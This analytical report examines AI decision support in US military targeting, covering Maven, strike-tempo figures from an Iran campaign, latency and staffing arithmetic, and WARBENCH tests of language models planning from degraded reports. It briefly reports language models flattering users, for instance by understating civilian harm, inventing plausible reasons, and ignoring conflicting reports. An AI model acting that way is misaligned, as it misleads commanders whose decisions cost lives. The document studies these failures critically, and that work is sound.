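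Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks stored intelligence. This addresses the right problem, but its value depends on which data the function can access. If it can access only the target database, it will find the old code and perhaps an old image. To find the 2019 note, it would also need access to the tool the analyst wrote it in. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many stale entries the function finds or how many correct ones it flags by mistake. Without those figures, the function could also strengthen the habit that Bloomberg's officials described, because staff who wrongly assumed that Maven checked the data would now have more reason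 to assume it.

A warning offers little protection if a hurried commander can dismiss it without explanation. The database could instead keep a stale target off the strike list until an analyst adds newer evidence or a named officer records why the strike cannot wait. The officer would have a good reason if the target were a launcher about to fire, but probably not if it were a low-priority building that had stood in the same place for more than a decade.

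## What faster processing gains and what it costs in checking

Some strikes are urgent. If the launcher in the valley is about to fire, each minute of checking gives it more time to fire or drive away. AI decision support saves a great deal of time between the sensor and the strike, but only at some steps.

### The parts of latency

Latency has six parts. The sensor collects an image, a network transmits it, and software or analysts process it by searching it for objects and combining it with other reports. Then people review the result, a commander approves the attack, and the weapon flies to the target. The table gives invented times for the launcher.

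| Part of latency | Manual processing | AI processing |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 2 min | 2 min |
| Transmission | 8 min | 8 min |
| Processing | 60 min | 1 min |
| Human review | 10 min | 10 min |
| Approval | 15 min | 15 min |
| Weapon flight | 5 min | 5 min |
| Total | 100 min | 41 min |

Processing is 60 times faster, but the weapon arrives only about 2.4 times sooner because the other steps take as long as before. Review and approval used to take a quarter of the total time and now take more than 60 per cent, so an officer under orders to save more time will consider shortening them first. Cutting the review from ten minutes to 20 seconds would only reduce the total to about 31 minutes.

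AI can also speed up the delivery of intelligence that people used to process by hand. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that intelligence about Iranian threats would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit manually. According to Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026), AI tools now convert Top Secret material to the lower Secret level and deliver it in two to three seconds, under human supervision. Conley said the command has data showing this saved many aircraft, but he gave no numbers. A false warning usually leads to nothing worse than a detour for the pilot, so less checking is easier to justify here than before a strike.

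Much of the time armed forces have saved since the 1990s did not require AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) describes two training flights soon after the Kosovo war. British Harrier pilots, guided to a target by voice, needed about ten minutes to find it. American F-16 pilots with a simple data link found and attacked theirs in less than a minute. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a pressure group, credits Maven's development with cutting the time needed to pass on targeting data from 12 hours in 2020 to under a minute. That figure covers only the handover of data, not the whole time from sighting to strike.

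Approval can take far longer than any of this. During the Kosovo war, more than a dozen countries had a say over targets, and approving a target took 14 days on average. Software can send an official a request immediately, but the official still has to decide. Software can shorten the weapon's flight only by suggesting a closer aircraft or launcher. Major General Daniel Leaf told the magazine that if the nearest aircraft is 20 minutes away, no data link will make the attack happen in nine minutes.

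### Age of information

To know how far to trust the map at a given moment, a commander needs a different measure, the age of information, which is the present time minus the time of the newest observation received. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) contrasts this measure with latency and defines it, in symbols, as

*A*(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*),

where *t* is the present time and *u*(*t*) is the time at which the source produced the newest update that has arrived.

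Suppose a satellite photographs the valley every six hours, starting at 06:00, and each image takes 40 minutes to reach the headquarters. The first image is 40 minutes old when it arrives at 06:40, and six hours and 40 minutes old when the noon image replaces it at 12:40. The average age of the latest available image is the delivery time plus half the interval between images, or 40 + 180 = 220 minutes.

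If software cuts the delivery time to one minute, the average age falls by only 18 per cent, to 181 minutes. A second satellite that halved the interval between observations would lower the average age to 130 minutes, even with the old delivery time. Where observations are rare, adding a sensor therefore keeps the map more current than speeding up the software.

Faster software can make information older by the time someone acts on it. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys ways to calculate age in systems where updates queue, and possible targets awaiting review can form such a queue. Suppose software finds 60 possible targets an hour and a team reviews 50 an hour in order of arrival. After 12 hours, 120 are waiting, and the newest will wait almost two and a half hours. For moving targets, the team would do better to review the newest first and discard the old ones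 unless a sensor finds them again.

### Moving launchers and fixed buildings

If nobody knows which way the launcher drove off, it could be anywhere in a circle around its last observed position. The radius is its speed *v* multiplied by the time *t* since the observation, so the area to search is π(*vt*)² and grows with the square of the time. At 36 kilometres per hour, the launcher can get six kilometres away in ten minutes, which gives an area of 113 square kilometres. After one minute, the radius is only 600 metres and the area is 1.1 square kilometres, a hundredth as large.

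A smaller search area also makes it easier to identify the right vehicle. If there is one other vehicle per square kilometre, a drone that arrives after ten minutes has to distinguish the launcher from more than a hundred others, while one that arrives after a minute has to rule out only about one. Speed therefore improves accuracy even if the sensor and the recognition software stay the same.

The gain is smaller when the launcher has to stay on a road. If the road has no junctions, the stretch where the launcher could be shrinks from 12 kilometres to 1.2. The launcher can also move during all the other steps. Cutting the total time from 100 minutes to 41, as in the earlier table, cuts the circle's area to about a sixth, but that still leaves some 1,900 square kilometres, so the staff would have to find the launcher again before firing.

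The 1991 Gulf War showed how badly a slow process can fail against mobile targets. According to Marzolf (2004) in *Time-Critical Targeting*, coalition aircraft flew more than 4,700 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but postwar intelligence found no proof that they had destroyed any Scuds. Launch crews could fire and leave before an aircraft arrived. Marzolf suggested keeping small weapons in the air above places where launchers were likely to appear. This would nearly eliminate the flight time, but someone would have to predict the right places.

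A building doesn't move, so its recorded position stays accurate however long processing takes. The risk of error depends on the age of the evidence behind its entry in the target database. In the earlier example, an entry based on ten-year-old evidence had a 9.6 per cent chance of being wrong. Processing that target two hours faster lowers the risk by about two in a million, while spending those two hours on a recent image and a search of public sources could remove most of it. Faster processing could not have corrected the old entry for the school in Minab either.

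People come and go at fixed sites, so a check for civilians near a building has to be recent even if the building's classification is sound. Quick processing of a live drone feed does help with this.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure for the labor Maven saves comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reported in 2024 that the XVIII Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps' cell had roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell drew on more than 2,000 staff. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors over about eight months and watched one development exercise.

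A hundredfold saving would still be large if the figures were quite imprecise, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war. Soldiers in an exercise don't face an enemy who is jamming their links and shooting back. The 2,000 may also have done work that now happens outside the cell, such as labelling images and maintaining software. The comparison covers efficiency but includes no error rates for either cell.

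Later publications repeat the figure with different dates. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place it in 2022, while CSIS links it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Both rely on the same CSET research, so their agreement on the figure does not independently confirm it.

Army leaders hope that such software will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split this work, with one person on each decision, they would have 72 seconds for each. That may be plenty of time to dismiss a tractor, but it would be very little for checking whether a building is still a barracks.

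### The pace of strikes in the Iran war

The figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours comes from the US military. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave it at a briefing on 2 March 2026, transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Defense One (2026) took the same number from fact sheets and statements by military units. The figure counts targets struck, whether or not the intelligence about them was right. According to Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*, a target can be a single launcher, radar or bunker as well as a larger installation, so one base may count as many targets.

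The military has not said how much of this pace was due to AI. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that partly credits AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but does not give the earlier number or say how much of the increase came from having more aircraft and missiles in place.

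CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at about 6,000 targets after 13 days. Later versions gave more than 11,000 by 28 March and more than 13,000 in the 6 April update. The daily averages below are calculated from these rounded totals.

| Period | Targets struck in the period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–13 | about 5,000 | 420 |
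| Days 14–29 | about 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | about 2,000 | 220 |

The military struck fastest on the first day, when it could draw on targets prepared before the war, and the pace then fell by more than three-quarters. If the software's speed had been the main limit, the pace should have held steady or risen as the staff gained practice. Preparation therefore seems to explain at least part of the first day's total. The pace may also have fallen because crews tired, munitions ran low or the enemy hid its remaining targets. O'Connor relates that by July Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted.

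### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with human crews in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies and military programmers built planning tools in a couple of weeks. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

The second experiment involved choosing the best available weapon for each target. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), crews produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that not all of the software's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and noticing them takes expertise. Air &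 Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes the same warning.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favourable account, describing the software as about as accurate as the crews. It also reports that a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The two accounts are compatible if the crews also produced some unworkable plans.

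Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be wrong, and a person spending one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check them all. People don't need 300 solutions to one problem, but if they see only a few, the software selects which ones.

The third experiment, in September 2025, covered whole plans for harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid.

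This appears to be good evidence that speed doesn't always reduce accuracy. However, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the conditions favoured the software. The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the crews forgot some of what they had read. The company behind the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its software could use.

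The 97 per cent figure is for one of several tools, and published accounts do not include the others' results. Producing options is also only one of 13 steps the Air Force identifies in making an executable plan. In January 2026, Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, though the tools and the models behind them have probably improved since.

For commanders who rely on uncertain information, the most important limit is that the software planned from data the organisers had prepared. The published results do not cover what happens when a target's position is an hour old or its classification is wrong. With such errors, a tactically valid plan can still send aircraft to a school. Organisers could test for this by putting outdated entries into the briefing documents and counting how often crews and software detected them.

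### How many people the checking takes

Suppose a proper check of one target takes two hours, because a reviewer has to find the newest evidence, compare images, search public sources and look for civilians nearby. Checking a thousand targets would then take 2,000 staff hours. Finishing in one day would require about 83 people working 24 hours without a break, or 250 people each working an eight-hour shift. If two people had to check each target independently, the number of staff needed would double.

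A cell of 20 people working around the clock has 480 staff hours a day, or 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. At the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reported spending on each of Lavender's targets, one person could review all 1,000 in under six hours. The two-hour figure is an assumption, and the US military has not published how long its reviewers spent on each target in Iran.

Targets prepared in advance need fewer people to check them because the checking doesn't have to fit into the day of the attack. Caine described the first strikes as the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, and said that long-range weapons and aircraft hit hundreds of pre-planned targets. If 800 of the 1,000 targets were prepared beforehand, about seven people working eight-hour shifts could have checked them over the previous 30 days.

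An early check also goes out of date, so each prepared target needs a shorter one just before the attack. Rechecking 800 targets at 15 minutes each takes 200 hours, and checking the 200 new targets at the full two hours each takes another 400. The total is 600 staff hours on the day, or 25 people on duty around the clock instead of 83. The shorter check is enough only if the first check used recent evidence and the second looks for changes since then.

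The workload for the whole campaign looks manageable even without any preparation. At two hours each, 13,000 targets would take 26,000 hours, or about 86 people working eight-hour shifts for 38 days. But people trained to vet targets were already scarce in 2017, so a shortage of them, or a decision not to wait for them, seems to explain thin checking better than the number of targets does.

### Where the saved time goes

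Supporters of these systems argue that they give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing them. The percentages sound like a rough estimate, but they can illustrate how much time software might save. Suppose it cuts the time for gathering data by nine-tenths. A team that needed 100 hours for a set of targets, 97 for gathering and three for analysis, would now need 9.7 hours for gathering. It could use the 87.3 hours saved in several ways.

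| What the team does with its 100 hours | Number of targets | Analysis time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Works as before, without the software | 1× | 1× |
| Keeps the same number of targets | 1× | 30× |
| Doubles the number of targets | 2× | 13× |
| Keeps the same analysis time | 8× | 1× |

So the software could allow both more targets and more thought about each. A commander could instead keep the same number of targets and the same analysis time, with about one-eighth of the people. The Scarlet Dragon figure describes this kind of reduction, from 2,000 staff to 20. It frees many people for other jobs but gives the remaining 20 no extra time for judgement.

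Critics expect commanders to use the time saved to pursue more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that Maven can process damage reports after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes. Each strike can then quickly add to the reviewers' work. Klare also quotes Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality".

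Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more optimistic. They expect similar software to make planning air missions faster and less labour-intensive while maintaining quality and human judgement. Their forecast is about tools that do not exist yet, while the critics are using the number of strikes to infer how reviewers worked. Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, takes a middle position in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Brennan accepts that AI brought large gains in speed during the war but argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

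*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced the Maven software there in December 2017. It found more civilian harm afterwards and no evidence that Maven had reduced it. This counts against the hope that AI automatically makes strikes more careful, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the increase. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm even without Maven.

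One case in the same investigation shows how software can detect something faster than people can check what it is. During the 2019 raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim. The detection was correct, but finding out who was in the vehicle would have taken longer. The commander may have felt unable to wait because the raid was under way about 300 metres from the vehicle.

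The critics have the better case so far on the Iran war, because the results officials publicised were the number of targets and the speed of the process. If reviewers had gained time for each target, the Pentagon would probably have said so. But this inference rests only on what officials didn't say, and a large team could have reviewed 1,000 targets carefully.

Records of the reviews could show whether commanders used the time the software saved for judgement or for more targets. The records would need to include how many minutes each reviewer spent on a target, which evidence the reviewer opened, and how old the newest item was. As Maven spread, the minutes per target should have risen or at least held steady in the first case and fallen in the second. The share of targets that reviewers rejected is harder to interpret, since a fall could mean either that reviewers were careless or that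 the proposals had improved.

An exercise could measure how faster processing affects accuracy. Organisers could hide 50 known errors, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, among 1,000 targets and randomly assign teams different workloads, with and without the software. If teams with the software handled twice as many targets and still caught as many of the errors, supporters would be right that speed need not worsen judgement. If they caught fewer, the organisers could return them to their old workload and see whether they then reported the errors they had missed.

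## How language models handle missing and contradictory reports

Much of the information a headquarters receives is text, such as patrol reports, translated intercepts and analysts' notes. Object-recognition software can't use it, and people read it slowly. A language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict likely next words, can search and condense thousands of reports in minutes.

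An analyst could ask such a model in ordinary English where the launcher in the valley was last reported. The analyst could also ask whether launches tend to follow a certain kind of radio message, a pattern that may span thousands of detections. The model could draft several plans for the attack, which the military calls courses of action.

### What language models do in Maven

In Palantir's public demonstrations, the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite images, and the analyst then questions a chatbot about it, according to NDTV. Albergotti reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents in the Maven Smart System. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helped coordinate Maven's other parts, and notes that the parts that combine data and assess damage predate language models.

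Reports differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, whereas Defense One says it did not directly recommend any. The Decoder's figure matches the number of targets the military reported striking that day, so The Decoder may be crediting Claude with the work of Maven as a whole. But a model can influence the choice of a target without proposing one, because an officer who reads only its summary of forty reports can't consider anything the summary leaves out.

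*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon dropped Claude in 2026 after its maker, Anthropic, insisted on contract limits on mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, and that an appeals court upheld the company's blacklisting in September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that month that all the Maven work had moved to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build applications choose among them (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

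Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Neither gave error rates. Users' preferences are weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who reads only the summary can't tell which report is missing from it.

### Four reports and one summary

Suppose that by half past nine the staff has four reports about the launcher.

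| Time | Report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 06:10 | Probably a launcher, beside the bridge | Satellite image |
| 08:40 | Nothing at the bridge, fresh tracks of a heavy vehicle leading north | Drone video |
| 09:05 | Launcher may be in a barn south of the bridge | Informant, who heard it from a neighbour |
| 09:20 | Launcher in a barn south of the bridge | Nearby brigade, passing on the same informant's story |

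A language model might condense the reports to "Two sources place a missile launcher in a barn south of the bridge." The sentence is fluent and close to the wording of the last two reports, but it would mislead a commander because it counts one informant twice and turns "may be" into a fact. It also omits the tracks leading north, so the commander has no reason to send a drone that way.

Losing sources and dates does the most lasting damage, because readers need them to notice the other errors. If both barn reports carried the informant's code number, readers could see that they were one report. Details also disappear each time someone summarises a summary, as when a brigade reports to a division and the division to a corps. If each summary keeps 90 per cent of the sources and dates, 73 per cent remain after three rounds and 59 per cent after five. Staff officers lose details this way too,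 but software makes it easy to add more rounds.

Language models can smooth over a contradiction because they favour what is typical in their training data. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, illustrate this with an altered riddle. It states that a surgeon is a boy's father and then asks how the surgeon is related to the boy. A model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which is the right answer to the well-known version, where the surgeon's sex is not stated. Newer models may well answer the altered riddle correctly. In a military setting, a model might similarly summarise a report of a school inside a naval base as a report of a naval training building. Such an error would be particularly harmful because the reports that contradict expectations are often the ones a commander most needs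 to see.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that language models can present false information confidently and invent reasons for a recommendation. These reasons tend to match what the user expects rather than how the model reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in a policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, that models can also flatter users. For example, a model might give a low estimate of civilian harm because a higher one would hinder the mission. They say researchers have observed such failures in experiments and that these failures could plausibly occur in military use.

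Careful wording can make a guess easier to recognise. Probasco and colleagues compare a display that gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one that reports that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs. The second version prompts the reader to ask how many cases there were. If there were only ten, nine ended in unrest, which would happen about one time in eight even if the true rate were 70 per cent.

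### Different answers to the same question

Most chatbots choose each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) examined this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model played a national leader and rated from 0 to 100 whether to order a military intervention. Each of the five scenarios had seven conditions that could be high or low, such as the chance of victory, domestic support and expected civilian deaths, giving 128 combinations per scenario and 640 in all. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times.

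The answers varied more between identical runs when victory was likely, which added 2.1 points to their standard deviation, and when domestic support was high, which added 1.8. Neither condition clearly affected the variation in the scenario about defending a partner country, and the other five conditions had no clear effect overall. Likely victory and high support also raised the average score by 23 and 26 points, respectively. This may explain the greater variation, because scores without them were near the bottom of the scale and had little room to vary.

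Chupilkin doesn't give the average spread between identical runs, but the published figures set an upper limit. The standard deviation of all 64,000 scores was 21.8 points, and the scenarios and conditions explained 77 per cent of the variance. Even if random variation between runs caused all of the remaining 23 per cent, its standard deviation would be 21.8 × √0.23, or about 10 points. A difference of that size could move a score from 45 to 55, changing the answer from no to yes.

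Switching models made a bigger difference. In one scenario, about a war over spheres of influence, GPT-4o scored an average of 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 39. These models are now old, and choosing whether to go to war is a different task from summarising reports, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much models would differ in Maven. But where users can choose their model, two officers could receive different assessments of the same reports without knowing why. A summary's provenance should therefore include the model and version.

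Staff can detect some of this variation by asking the model the same question several times. If the answers differ, someone should read the original reports. Five matching answers are weaker evidence than five independent assessments, because one model produced them all from the same reports. Copies of one report in a fused track have the same problem.

### The WARBENCH test

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on drafting plans from incomplete or contradictory reports, a task closer to staff work. The paper does not report how much the plans varied between identical runs.

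The test has 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. One resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Rebels hold a six-storey building that overlooks the government's supply route, and a maternity hospital with more than 800 people inside stands just behind the building. The government troops have four tanks with 18 main-gun rounds between them, and a dust storm limits visibility. The model must write a plan to reopen the route.

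A plan could earn up to ten points: three for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. The total, divided by ten, is the decision quality score. Three language models marked every plan against the scoring guide, and Li and colleagues averaged the three marks.

Li and colleagues simulated missing intelligence by deleting 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of a scenario's sentences. They simulated contradictory intelligence by replacing the same shares of the tactical data with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. Every model received the same deletions and replacements.

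Li and colleagues tested nine models in January and February 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the leading commercial models. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick were large open models, and Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B were small enough to run on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with complete information. The table gives its scores in the conditions for which they report exact figures.

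| Information in the scenario | Decision quality | Loss compared with complete information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 | none |
| 20% missing | 0.82 | 2% |
| 40% missing | 0.74 | 12% |
| 60% missing | 0.52 | 38% |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 | 43% |

Contradictory information lowered scores more than missing information did. Claude scored lower with 40 per cent of the data contradictory than with 60 per cent of the sentences missing. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 0.17 to 0.06 at the same level of contradiction. The small models did badly even with complete information, but a unit may have to rely on one when the enemy has jammed its links and its reports are least complete.

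Commanders often have to decide with this much information missing. Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's rule of thumb that commanders need at least 40 per cent of the information but will probably act too late if they wait for more than 70 per cent. A commander who followed this rule literally would decide with 30 to 60 per cent missing, the range in which Claude's score dropped most steeply.

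Li and colleagues also read the plans to see what went wrong. When information was missing, the models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the deletions removed details about terrain and civilians but left the troop numbers, the models often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, the models tended to base the plan on one version and ignore the others. An enemy could exploit this by planting a detailed false report.

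Some plans contradicted themselves. In the N'Djamena scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed a fake radio warning of a helicopter attack, although its plan mentioned that the storm had grounded the helicopters. The same plan kept tank fire away from the building to protect the hospital, but ordered snipers to shoot at fuel cans on vehicles that, according to Li and colleagues, stood in the courtyard next to it.

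### How far the scores apply to a real staff

The steep drop partly reflects the design of the test. Removing 60 per cent of a scenario may also remove some of the targets on the scoring guide, which no planner could then find. In the contradictory version, the conflicting report replaced the original, so a model could notice the conflict only if the rest of the text still supported the original. Li and colleagues did not test human officers on the same damaged scenarios. Officers' scores would probably have fallen too, but the study does not show whether they would have fallen less than the models'.

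The scoring guide has no points for recognising uncertainty. A plan that delayed the attack and sent a drone to check contradictory reports might be the best choice in the field but lose marks for timing. The observation that models ignored conflicting reports is therefore more informative than the scores, although Li and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

The marking has weaknesses too. The three models that did it were also among those tested, so each marked its own plans. Li and colleagues compared the markers with human experts on 27 scenarios, but they report accuracy only for yes-or-no legal judgements, not for decision quality.

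A real staff, by contrast, receives reports over hours, knows which units sent them, and can ask for another look. The gaps in its reports aren't random, because an enemy hides the most valuable equipment first and a jammer can cut off every report from one sensor at once. WARBENCH also tests models on plans rather than summaries, so it gives only indirect evidence about what summaries leave out.

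The makers of the commercial models have since released much stronger ones, which probably score higher, at least with complete information. It is less clear whether they also handle contradictions better, since even Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine, lost 43 per cent. WARBENCH is good evidence that a model that plans well from complete information may not do so from conflicting reports, but its exact scores shouldn't be applied to the models now in Maven.

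### Contradictions that people miss

Language models might also find contradictions that people overlook. Albergotti argues for AI in targeting partly because software can take in far more information than the current system of human analysts. A headquarters with 1,000 reports has 499,500 pairs that could conflict, too many for any staff to compare. In a database like the one used for Minab, one pair might be an analyst's note about a new fence and an entry that still lists the building as naval.

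The difficulty is the base rate. Suppose that 50 of the pairs really conflict, and that a model finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would report 45 real conflicts and about 5,000 false ones. If software first grouped the reports by object, with 200 objects and five reports on each, only 2,000 pairs would remain. The same model would then report the 45 real conflicts and about 20 false ones, which an analyst could check in a day. (The rates are invented, and the grouping works only if the software assigns each report to the right object.)

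The models in WARBENCH often passed over conflicts, but Li and colleagues had asked them for a plan, not a list of contradictions, so the results may not count against this idea. Models can do better when the instructions say exactly what to look for. When Li and colleagues tested five models as markers, judging whether plans broke the law, the models agreed with human experts 71 per cent of the time using their own judgement and 89 per cent with an expert checklist. The share of lawful plans they wrongly judged unlawful fell from 20 per cent to 6 per cent. The test had only 27 scenarios, so the gain was four or five more correct answers per model, but all five improved.

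REASON, a US intelligence research programme, has a similar aim. Probasco and colleagues describe it as a narrow tool for challenging analysts' conclusions and improving their arguments. In the launcher example, such a tool would only need to point out that the tracks lead north and the barn is to the south.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Probasco and colleagues recommend limiting a language model to a defined set of tested tasks. They describe a program that works out which ground a sniper can see, which is easy to check, and contrast it with chatbots that developers present as assistants for everything from reading intelligence to sending orders to drones. Because such a chatbot accepts any question, users are likely to try it on untested tasks. The checklist result gives this recommendation some support, although it comes from comparing two ways of doing one task rather than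 narrow and broad systems. Limiting the tasks reduces flexibility, which is much of the reason for using a language model.

Source links would directly address the loss of provenance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a ranked list of targets in which each entry includes its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. Their example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. A link can lead to another summary, or to a genuine report that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

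Someone also has to open the links and compare each sentence with the report it cites. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds of one person's time per strike, down from roughly four working hours. Software could reject any sentence without a source and a date, but a person would still need time to make the comparison.

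Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep a readable record of the model's reasoning. This is a weaker check than a link to the original report, because the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the answer. Reasoning before answering does seem to help a little. In the five WARBENCH models with a built-in reasoning mode, it raised decision quality by an average of 0.02 and compliance with the law by 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest a simpler method, which is to instruct the model to list three legal constraints before recommending a plan, but they did not test it. A similar instruction to list contradictions first would be easy to try.

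The evidence is clearest for testing on degraded data. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with complete information but 0.48 when the data was degraded, and a test using only complete information would have missed the drop. Degraded-data tests find weaknesses but don't repair them, and the results are hard to turn into rules. For example, a commander can't follow a rule to switch the model off when 40 per cent of the information is missing, because nobody in the field knows what share is missing. Known contradictions are easier to count, so a workable rule would require a person to read the original reports whenever two of them disagree about a target.

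CSET also recommends safeguards for the organisation using the model. Commanders should decide when and where their units may use it, operators who support lethal operations should pass an examination, and units should renew their certification regularly. CSET bases some of these safeguards on existing military safety programmes, which makes them practical, but it presents no trial showing that they reduce errors with language models.

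Regular recertification matters more now that the Pentagon changes models often. Tests of Claude inside Maven no longer applied to the system once other models had replaced Claude, and Michael said that the lead among AI companies may change every month. Repeating a test like WARBENCH for each new model would take fairly little work. Preparing its 136 scenarios took roughly 400 to 700 hours, at three to five hours each, but a military could reuse its own set for years if it kept the scenarios out of the models' training data.

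## How people use machine advice of uncertain quality

A warning or a well-calibrated confidence score prevents a mistake only if the person who sees it takes it into account. People may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right and there is good reason to trust it. People can also overlook correct data because a colleague has already told them something else, as the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes did in 1988.

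### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus had just left Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport shared by civil and military aircraft, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced radar and air-defence system. The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats at the time, and one of its guns had jammed.

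Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry and had the tapes of the tracks Aegis recorded. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, found that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It stayed inside its air corridor and sent only the ordinary code the airport had assigned. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the firing, and the captain knew of a possible threat for less than four of them.

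### A military code from the wrong aircraft

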